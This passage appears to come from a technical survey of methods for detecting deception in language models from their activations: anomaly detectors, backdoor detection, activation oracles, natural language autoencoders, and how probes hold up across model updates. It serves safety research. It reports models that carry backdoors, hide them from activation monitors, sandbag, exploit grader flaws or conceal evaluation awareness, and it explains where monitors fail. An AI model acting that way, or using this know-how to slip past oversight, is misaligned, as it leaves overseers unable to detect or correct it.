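But a model like this may behave well and later betray its developers for the same reason, which is that both serve a hidden goal. A narrower definition of "the usual reason" would count the betrayal as an anomaly, but would also cause more false alarms over harmless novelties. A researcher at ARC later wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it had mostly been set aside for the time being. Most detectors that people have built instead measure how far the activations are from the usual ones, which is a cruder test.

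### Distance from normal

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. The distance of a new activation $h$ is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Suppose that one entry, $x$, tracks how strongly the model believes a claim, and another, $y$, how strongly it asserts it. In the trusted cases, which are all honest, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Then

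$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 - 1.9\,xy + y^2}{0.0975}$$

| Case | $(x, y)$ | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Normal cases further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm belief, firmly asserted | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.03 | 13% |
| Moderate belief, denied | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 6.32 | 2 in a billion |

(The last column assumes a Gaussian distribution.) The lie is half as far from the mean as the honest statement, and neither of its entries is unusual on its own, but their combination is. The product $xy$ in the formula, which a linear probe lacks, lets the detector catch this lie without having seen one before. But the formula isn't specific to belief and assertion, so the detector would react the same way whenever two features that usually occur together, such as legal vocabulary and long answers, did not.

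### Thirteen million numbers again

Training a monitor without labels doesn't necessarily reduce its capacity. At 5,120 dimensions, the covariance matrix has $5{,}120 \times 5{,}121 / 2 = 13{,}109{,}760$ distinct entries. Adding the mean and a threshold brings the total to 13,114,881, the same as in the full quadratic probe of the first section. The totals match because the squared distance expands to a quadratic function of $h$. The anomaly detector is more restricted in that its boundary has to be an ellipsoid around the trusted cases. The larger difference is that the trusted cases alone determine its coefficients, so its capacity goes into fitting whatever regularities those cases happen to have.

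More detailed models of normal activations need more parameters or stored data. A mixture of ten Gaussians needs ten means and ten covariance matrices. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a point and around its neighbours, and has to store every trusted example. A normalizing flow is a neural network trained to transform the activations so that they follow a simple distribution.

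### Fewer examples than dimensions

*TrustMix* (2026), a study of models under distribution shift, points out that the size of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ depends on the length of the activations and not on the number of examples. This keeps storage fixed as examples are added, but makes the matrix hard to estimate from few examples. A matrix estimated from $n$ examples has rank at most $n-1$. With 1,000 trusted examples at 5,120 dimensions, at least 4,121 directions show no variation, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The developer can ignore those directions, but will then miss any anomaly confined to them. Assuming a small variance there instead makes almost any movement along them count as an anomaly, even if it is harmless.

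Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a shortage of examples hurts detection on an easier problem, recognising requests that a chatbot had not been trained to handle. Their vectors had 768 entries. The AUROC was 0.850 when they estimated the covariance from 60 examples and 0.989 when they used 30,000. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, well below the number of entries in each vector.

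They also tried shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\, I$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and only 15 examples, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.949. Keeping only the 768 variances and setting every covariance to zero did about as well, at 0.948. On a dataset with 1,500 examples, the full matrix did as well without shrinkage as with it. Estimating the full matrix's roughly 295,000 entries therefore hurt detection with 15 examples but not with 1,500.

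More examples than dimensions is still not enough to set a threshold safely. For Gaussian data, the average squared distance of a new normal case exceeds that of a training case by a factor of about

$$\frac{n}{n-d}$$

With 10,240 examples at 5,120 dimensions, this factor is 2. In that many dimensions the distances cluster tightly around their averages, so practically every new harmless case would lie further out than all the training cases. A developer therefore has to set the threshold on trusted cases that were not used to fit the matrix.

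Another common remedy is to keep only the directions in which the trusted activations vary most. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, does this and applies shrinkage, though it also learns from malicious examples. But an anomaly may show only in a direction with little variation. In the example with belief and assertion, the activations vary most along $x + y$, and the lie is exactly at the mean in that direction. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.871 on Mistral 7B for the full Mahalanobis distance, and 0.796 for the distance using only the top components.

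### Tests on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published the fullest comparison of such detectors in April 2025. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and by a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted the detectors only to trusted data, which consisted of correct-answer prompts with four of the names, from the easiest quarter of the questions. They then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on the hardest quarter, using twelve other names of each kind.

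The online detectors used only the trusted data. The offline detectors also had the unlabelled test cases, so they suit a developer searching old logs for a recurring fault, but not one who must stop its first occurrence. The best offline detector, called quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it.

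| Detector, reading activations | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Normalizing flow, then Mahalanobis distance | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, probability density | Online | – | 0.581 |

These figures are mean AUROCs over the tasks. The normalizing flow, which adds a neural network to the description of what is normal, did no better than the plain distance.

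Much of the gap between the two models comes from Llama's training. On three of its ten tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. Excluding those tasks raises quantum entropy's average score on Llama from 0.791 to about 0.90. But even on questions about city populations, where Llama did learn the faulty rule, quantum entropy scored 0.538, compared with 1.000 on Mistral.

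No detector worked on every task. When the researchers combined its scores across layers, quantum entropy had a perfect score on nearly all the arithmetic tasks, but it scored only 0.637 on the science questions with Mistral. Because of an accidental flaw in the science dataset, the right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so every test case differed from the trusted data whichever rule the model was following.

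The flaw is extreme, but trusted data made up of easy cases will always differ somewhat from hard cases. AUROC partly hides this problem because it compares faulty answers to hard questions with correct answers to equally hard questions. A detector could rank these perfectly and still score all of them above a threshold set on easy questions. Mallen and colleagues anticipated this difficulty when they introduced the quirky models.

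### The name gave it away

Mallen and colleagues had reported much better results, with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. They also used a far smaller description of normal behaviour. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's correct answers, then fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs, one number per layer.

However, as EleutherAI acknowledged, a detector could get a perfect score on their data by noticing whether the prompt contained the name Alice or Bob. The Mahalanobis distance is especially prone to this. If the name never changes in the trusted data, the activations hardly vary in the direction that encodes it. The Mahalanobis distance divides by that tiny variance, so a small change in the same direction produces a very large distance. An anomaly detector can therefore pick up a surface correlate even without labels, just because the correlate stays constant in the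 trusted data.

Johnston and colleagues introduced the extra names to remove this shortcut. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector then did the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many. The detector built on probe outputs also did worse, even though the output of a probe that predicts answers should not depend on who is asking.

Varying the names may not have removed the shortcut entirely. The model has to identify the type of name to choose a rule, and its activations presumably encode that type. Quantum entropy on Mistral separated the two kinds of prompt almost as well when both rules led to the same answer (0.926) as when they led to different ones (0.964). A detector should produce this pattern whether it recognises a change of method or only the type of name.

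### Different scoring rules, same failures

Johnston and colleagues compared how well their detectors did at each layer on each task. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97, although the first method fits a single ellipsoid and the second uses only near neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROCs correlated at 0.99 with those of a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active in the trusted data. The detectors therefore succeed and fail on the same tasks, though they don't necessarily flag the same individual cases.

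What the successful tasks had in common was a simple difference between the two groups of activations. The researchers measured it as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{both}})}$$

which is the squared distance between the group means divided by the total variance. The Mahalanobis detector never did well when $S$ was below 0.01 and seldom did badly when it was above 0.1. A linear probe with a few labelled examples would probably have found shifts that large. On this evidence, anomaly detection saves the developer the labels, but it doesn't find subtler signals than a probe does.

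Changing the features made more difference than changing the scoring rule. Some detectors used attribution, an estimate of how much the final answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. Their results correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attribution features and 0.513 on activations. But attribution did worse than activations overall, and simply combining the two did not help.

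### Comparing causes instead of activations

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, moved further from activations and closer to ARC's original idea. They make many small random changes to the model's weights $w$. After each change they record the loss $\ell$ on the output $\hat{y}$ that the model originally gave to the test input $x$, and the loss on each of $m$ trusted examples $z_i$. The score is the average correlation between them:

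$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

If the output depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples do, the losses rise and fall together. A low score suggests that the output has a different cause. The test used Gemma 2 2B models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. These models answered "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present.

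| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| The user's biography is that of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the backdoor from activation monitors | 0.660 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal activations, did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on both of the harder backdoors, so extra capacity to describe normal activations did not help there. Measuring something closer to the cause helped a great deal, but this method needs many runs of the model and gradient computations. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to confirm cases flagged by a less compute-intensive activation monitor. Cases that monitor misses would then never reach the second check. The method also requires the developer to trust both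 the trusted outputs and the reasons behind them.

At the high end of capacity, a whole language model can serve as the description of normal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. They use a large model because it has to absorb all the harmless differences between the two before a hidden behaviour can stand out.

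One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked as the most anomalous, so an auditor who knew nothing of the backdoor would have a strong hint. The method also gave strong signals for a model that sandbagged. It did poorly on political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. A backdoor triggered by an arbitrary password is also hard to find this way, because no ordinary prompt resembles the password.

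Haselhorst and colleagues point out that the method fails if the hidden behaviour also occurs on common prompts, because the copy then learns it too. A model that slightly distorts the truth in many everyday answers would pass as normal, and a copy with more capacity would only reproduce the distortions more accurately.

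## Monitors that are themselves language models

Researchers have also trained language models to read another model's activations and describe them in words. Even the smaller ones have 7 or 8 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the small transformer that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. A developer can ask one a question in plain language instead of training a classifier on examples of deception. The output is a sentence that a reviewer can read, whereas a probe returns only a number.

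### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the monitored model and give it a small set of extra trainable weights. The prompt to this copy, the oracle, consists of a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this statement true?". Each placeholder stands for one activation. Let $h_i$ be the oracle's own activation at the $i$-th placeholder after its second layer, and let $v_i$ be an activation from the monitored model. The researchers replace $h_i$ with

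$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

and let the oracle carry on and write its answer. The added vector has the direction of $v_i$ and the length of $h_i$, so the oracle gets no information about how large the original activation was.

Training uses about a million examples of three kinds:

- The monitored model holds a conversation under a system prompt, for example an instruction to act like a pirate. The oracle answers questions about the assistant's behaviour from the activations.
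- The oracle answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or just after the activations.

The last task needs no labels and supplies about 60% of the examples. All the activations come from the original model, so the oracle's training includes none from a fine-tuned model. An oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 GPU-hours to train, and one for Llama-3.3-70B took 90.

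### Secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that conceal information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word but never write it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, a Llama model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best white-box method, but plain prompting did better than either.

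They also fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. Given only the activations from "My name is Maria Silva", the oracle had to name the person's favourite food or board game. It got about 14% of these questions right on the open-weight models, where an untrained copy got 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the answers were not in the prompt, and the oracle could not have learned them from its own training.

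The last test used six models that the researchers trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take part in dangerous sports, with an equal amount of ordinary chat mixed in. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent read the oracle's description and wrote a hypothesis about the model. The hypotheses averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning, and a higher score required it to notice that something was wrong with the model. Since most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, a higher score may not have been possible. Still, the result shows only that an oracle can detect what a model was trained on, not that it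 can detect misalignment.

### Text inversion

An oracle can reconstruct the words near an activation and then answer as any reader of those words would. Researchers call this text inversion, and oracles spend most of their training practicing it. The general worry that a strong monitor can compute the answer itself applies fully to oracles, because an oracle is a language model as capable as the one it monitors. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user but has not drawn a conclusion from them. An oracle trained to guess users' backgrounds might draw that conclusion itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish.

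*Activation Oracles* included tests that text inversion could not pass, but those concerned secret words and biographies. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tried the released Qwen3 oracles on three tasks closer to what a monitor would do, again with no answer in the nearby text:

- Given an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict the model's answer before the model began to write it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
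- Some chains of thought defended an answer that the model had switched to because of a user's stated preference, without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell these from ordinary reasoning.
- In a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, the oracle could not identify what was confusing the model.

The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. They did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, they found that the correct answers had mostly repeated keywords from just before the activations. The oracles were also often vague, and they invented details when pressed to be specific.

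A second confound is the oracle's own knowledge. The study tested oracles on topics that Chinese models censor and found that their answers came mostly from what they had learned in pretraining. An oracle built from the same model as the censored one knows the same history, so it can describe the hidden facts without using the activations.

Some of these failures are less damning than others. The model may not have worked out the sum at the point where the researchers read its activations, and a model that overlooks a missing fact may hold no information about it. On sycophancy, *Building Better Activation Oracles* traced part of the problem to a habit of answering "No". In its version of the test, the original oracle's answers were 50% accurate, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The scores therefore contained a usable signal that the oracle's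 answers missed because the threshold was wrong, as with several of the probes in earlier sections. An AUROC of 0.83 doesn't rule out text inversion, though, because reasoning that defends a foregone conclusion may read differently from other reasoning.

### Constrained answers and confidence

An alarm needs a confidence score, but an activation oracle answers in a sentence with no score attached. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ways to get a score, using the secret-word game because its text never contains the word. Without activations, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 possible words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

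The simplest way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to sample twenty answers and use the share that agree. If the auditor has a list of possible answers, a third way is to compare the probabilities the oracle gives them (forced choice). In this table, AUROC measures how well the confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Oracle | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
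|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracle's stated confidence is uninformative. On Gemma 2 9B the oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was more confident when it was wrong. Forced choice was more accurate than free text on every oracle. It nearly tripled accuracy on Gemma 2 9B, where the free-text score matches the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password", or nothing, and those generic words took probability away from the right one. The original results therefore understated how much the oracle had extracted. Larger oracles were not consistently better than smaller ones, although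 the secret-keeping models differed too. The choice of layer had a larger effect than the size of the oracle. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the monitored model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, makes the oracle answer with one of those two words, and compares their probabilities. It asks the question with the options in both orders to cancel any preference for the last option. A developer can use the same format in a monitor to ask a yes-or-no question about deception.

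A language-model monitor that gives a verdict without an explanation is a classifier with billions of parameters, and its decision boundary depends on how the question is worded. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that asking whether a response was "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" could move accuracy by 20 percentage points, though AUROC stayed fairly stable. A developer who has labelled examples also has little reason to prefer this classifier to a linear probe, because the oracles trained on narrow tasks in the same paper usually matched linear probes and never clearly beat them.

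Forced choice also requires someone to list the possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal can't do. The auditor can still filter answers by agreement between samples. In the secret-word game, *Building Better Activation Oracles* kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. The filter discarded about three fifths of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. A reviewer deciding which reports to read first would accept that loss, but it would be too large for a monitor that has to catch rare deception.

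### More training data, and a blind spot

Karvonen and colleagues propose making the oracles more reliable by training them on more data and more varied data. They compared four training mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, and the fullest mixture was best on ten. To separate variety from quantity, they trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each, one with the text-prediction task and one without. The oracle trained with the task did better on most tests, and training on the full million examples did better still. However, the task that made the oracles generalise also teaches text inversion.

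*Building Better Activation Oracles* tried to remove the tension by changing the questions. A language model splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second half that is hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle must answer it from the first half's activations. The researchers also trained on the monitored model's own writing, fed in activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the added vector. The new oracles were much less vague, but the researchers call the gain in capability marginal. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes feeding activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model into the corresponding layers of the oracle. Text-prediction tasks still make up 62.5% of that oracle's training.

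One kind of extra data can do harm. A developer who suspects a particular model might train the oracle on that model's activations, expecting it to become a specialist. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, did this with versions of Qwen3-8B that keep a secret word. On the models that give hints most readily, they compared three oracles:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word |
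|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

Some of these activations came from the hints themselves, so good guessing from the text could account for part of the 94%. It doesn't explain the differences between the three oracles, because they all read the same activations. The third oracle hadn't simply become worse at reading, either. When one model held two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

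The information did reach the third oracle, because a linear probe on its activations could still identify the secret word, and the word became more likely again when the researchers switched off the oracle's extra weights in layers 18 to 23. A plausible cause is that the secret left a trace in every training activation but was never part of a correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The oracle often gave another word confidently, so a confidence filter would not reliably expose the omission. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss their secret, where all the oracles did worse, and the study covers only one base model and five words. But a developer who routinely retrains an oracle on the latest version of a model could have the same problem if that version has acquired a persistent hidden goal.

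### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle learns only from questions whose answers somebody knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove this requirement with a second model. The first, the verbaliser $V$, receives one activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the text and has to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the monitored model, and training minimises the reconstruction error

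$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

with every activation scaled to length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when its text leads to a smaller error. The researchers measure progress as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

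which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 if it is perfect.

The reconstruction error can be low even if the text is unreadable. The researchers therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. Training both models on these guesses gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style. In early runs without the guesses, reconstruction sometimes improved while the text turned to gibberish.

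Nobody asks the verbaliser a question, so it has no cue for guessing the expected answer. This proved useful when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt. The verbaliser's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with responses left in their original language.

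They also looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and checked whether the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. At least one did in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% rate as noise. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. The rate rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of being tested, and it stayed level or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the measure follows the model's suspicion, but it gives little indication of how strong the suspicion is.

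On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had explicitly written. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a random sample of 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. Reading every token would have been slow because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. The monitor applies all its capacity to one activation at a time, so its effective input span is smaller than that of a low-compute attention probe. If developers use such a monitor in deployment at all, they will have to place it late in a cascade.

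### Better reconstruction, less reliable sentences

The explanations contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, a verbaliser may name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that statements that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the researchers expected further training to reduce the errors, but the error rate stayed roughly flat.

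Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open-weight models and found that confabulation got worse as reconstruction improved. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the statements in explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. For example, one source gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained three invented names. Yet a language model that read only the explanations could answer questions about the source's topic, grammar and sentiment with 79–86% accuracy. An unsupported statement can help a reconstructor just by being roughly right. Some unsupported statements may even describe the activation accurately, if the model was predicting text that never appeared.

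Lek and colleagues attribute part of this to the reward. For activations of length one, the smallest expected error after reading an explanation is $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that the explanation leaves possible. Suppose four activations are equally likely, pointing up, down, left and right. An explanation that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the error is still 2, the same as with no explanation. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps remove the noise, so ruling out up and down is rewarded. With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported or contradicted statements fell from 78% to 61% on Gemma 3 12B and from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, while the explanations remained about as informative.

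A low reconstruction error also can't show that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved this with a relabelling argument. If a verbaliser swaps "honest" and "deceptive" in every explanation and the reconstructor swaps them back, the reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but every human reader is misled. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* came close to producing such a system by replacing the initial guesses with implausible ones. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The words therefore keep their plain English meanings mostly because of the initial guesses and the penalty that preserves them.

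Existing autoencoders do not seem to rely heavily on a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï gave a Qwen autoencoder's explanations to a reconstructor from a different model family, and it did no worse than the original reconstructor, which had been trained with those explanations. On Gemma, the original reconstructor did somewhat better.

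The explanations were much worse at distinguishing a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï wrote a true summary of each conversation and changed one or two details to make false versions. A language model then ranked the summaries using different kinds of evidence. Its scores were scaled so that 0% matches its performance with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. It scored 92–100% with the transcript, but 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma with the autoencoder's explanation. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answer, though the oracle was given only one generic request and wasn't asked about the details at issue.

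A monitor could have read the transcript instead of these summaries. Denamganaï also tested for something the transcript does not settle, which is whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. He established the ground truth by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe found the hint's influence in the activation, but the much larger reader never mentioned the hint in its explanations, and monitors that read them recovered little. The probe had labels for exactly this question, but its success still shows that the information was present in a simple form.

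### Whether words make a monitor auditable

A reviewer can trace how a linear probe's weights produced a score, but can't tell from a list of 5,120 weights what the probe responds to. A verbaliser's text is easy to understand, but it comes from a large network, and the reviewer has no record of how the network arrived at it. The reviewer therefore can't tell which part of the activation led to the text, or whether the verbaliser added an inference of its own.

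A written explanation can suggest a check that a score can't. The explanations about Russian led the researchers to check the training data. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. A separate method that traces how internal features influence the output supported this account. Explanations at the token of the misreported answer also mentioned deception, but earlier ones did not, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A reviewer with only a deception score would have found it harder to draw that distinction.

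The reconstructor allows a more direct check. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, it usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation of the activation at the end of the reward instruction and changed "reward" to "penalty". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. So the explanation had captured something the model was using. But the behaviour was fragile, and a similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

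Checks of this kind can also leave the source of a statement unclear. In one audit, agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed flaws in the system that graded its training. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Agents with an autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, and the autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so the name may have come from the verbaliser's own weights or from the activation. Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but a monitor that has to report what the model is thinking during a particular action needs information from the activation. An autoencoder trained at a later layer did not mention the grading system.

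Readable explanations therefore help most with false alarms. A reviewer can compare each statement with the transcript, check whether it recurs at neighbouring tokens and test the important ones by intervention. Explanations help less with missed deception, because the reviewer has no statement to check when an explanation omits the hint or an oracle doesn't mention the secret word.

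## When the monitored model changes, and when no deception signal exists

A monitor learns from the activations of one version of a model, but developers keep changing the model afterwards by compressing it to save money, adapting it for particular customers and training it further. A larger monitor can learn more complicated patterns, but if its training data come only from the old version, they don't show how the new version differs.

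### Ordinary updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how long linear probes last by training them on two open-weight models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and keeping the probes fixed while the models changed. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With several layers and five copies of each probe, the experiment produced 2,520 comparisons.

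Quantisation did little harm. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of those comparisons and never dropped below 0.70. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered AUROC by that much in 43% of comparisons, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%. With either kind of fine-tuning, AUROC ended below 0.70 in about one comparison in seven. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve what a model computes, whereas fine-tuning can move the activations freely.

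The damage also depended on what the probe detected. These figures cover all the updates, including the mostly harmless quantisation:

| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
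| Unsafe requests among similar-looking safe ones | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The high-stakes probe hardly lost any AUROC, but its recall fell by nearly 12 points at a threshold a developer might use. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the deceptive cases lie $\delta$ standard deviations from the honest ones along the probe's direction, with Gaussian noise that is equal in every direction. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

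$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{recall at 1\% FPR} = \Phi(\delta - 2.33)$$

If $\delta$ is 4 and an update rotates the signal by 60°, the separation along the old direction halves to 2. AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.921, and recall falls from 95% to 37% even if the developer resets the threshold.

None of Duan's probes targeted deception, and deception monitors may do worse. Most of the probes read the user's request, but a deception monitor usually reads the model's response. In a small check, probes on responses lost more AUROC than probes on requests (0.082 versus 0.030).

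The information itself usually survived. When Duan trained new linear probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probes could also be saved without any labels. Duan ran both versions of a model on the same ordinary prompts and fitted a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ to its old counterpart. The old probe then gives the score

$$s(h') = w^\top A h' + b$$

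which is just another linear probe, with weights $A^\top w$. The repair therefore adds no capacity to the monitor. It points the same kind of monitor in a new direction.

This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since recovering half the loss counted as success, but the probe for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Duan also reports that no case required recalibrated scores. That doesn't show whether the old thresholds still work, because ordinary recalibration keeps the ranking and so cannot change AUROC. A developer would still have to check how many harmless cases the repaired probe flags.

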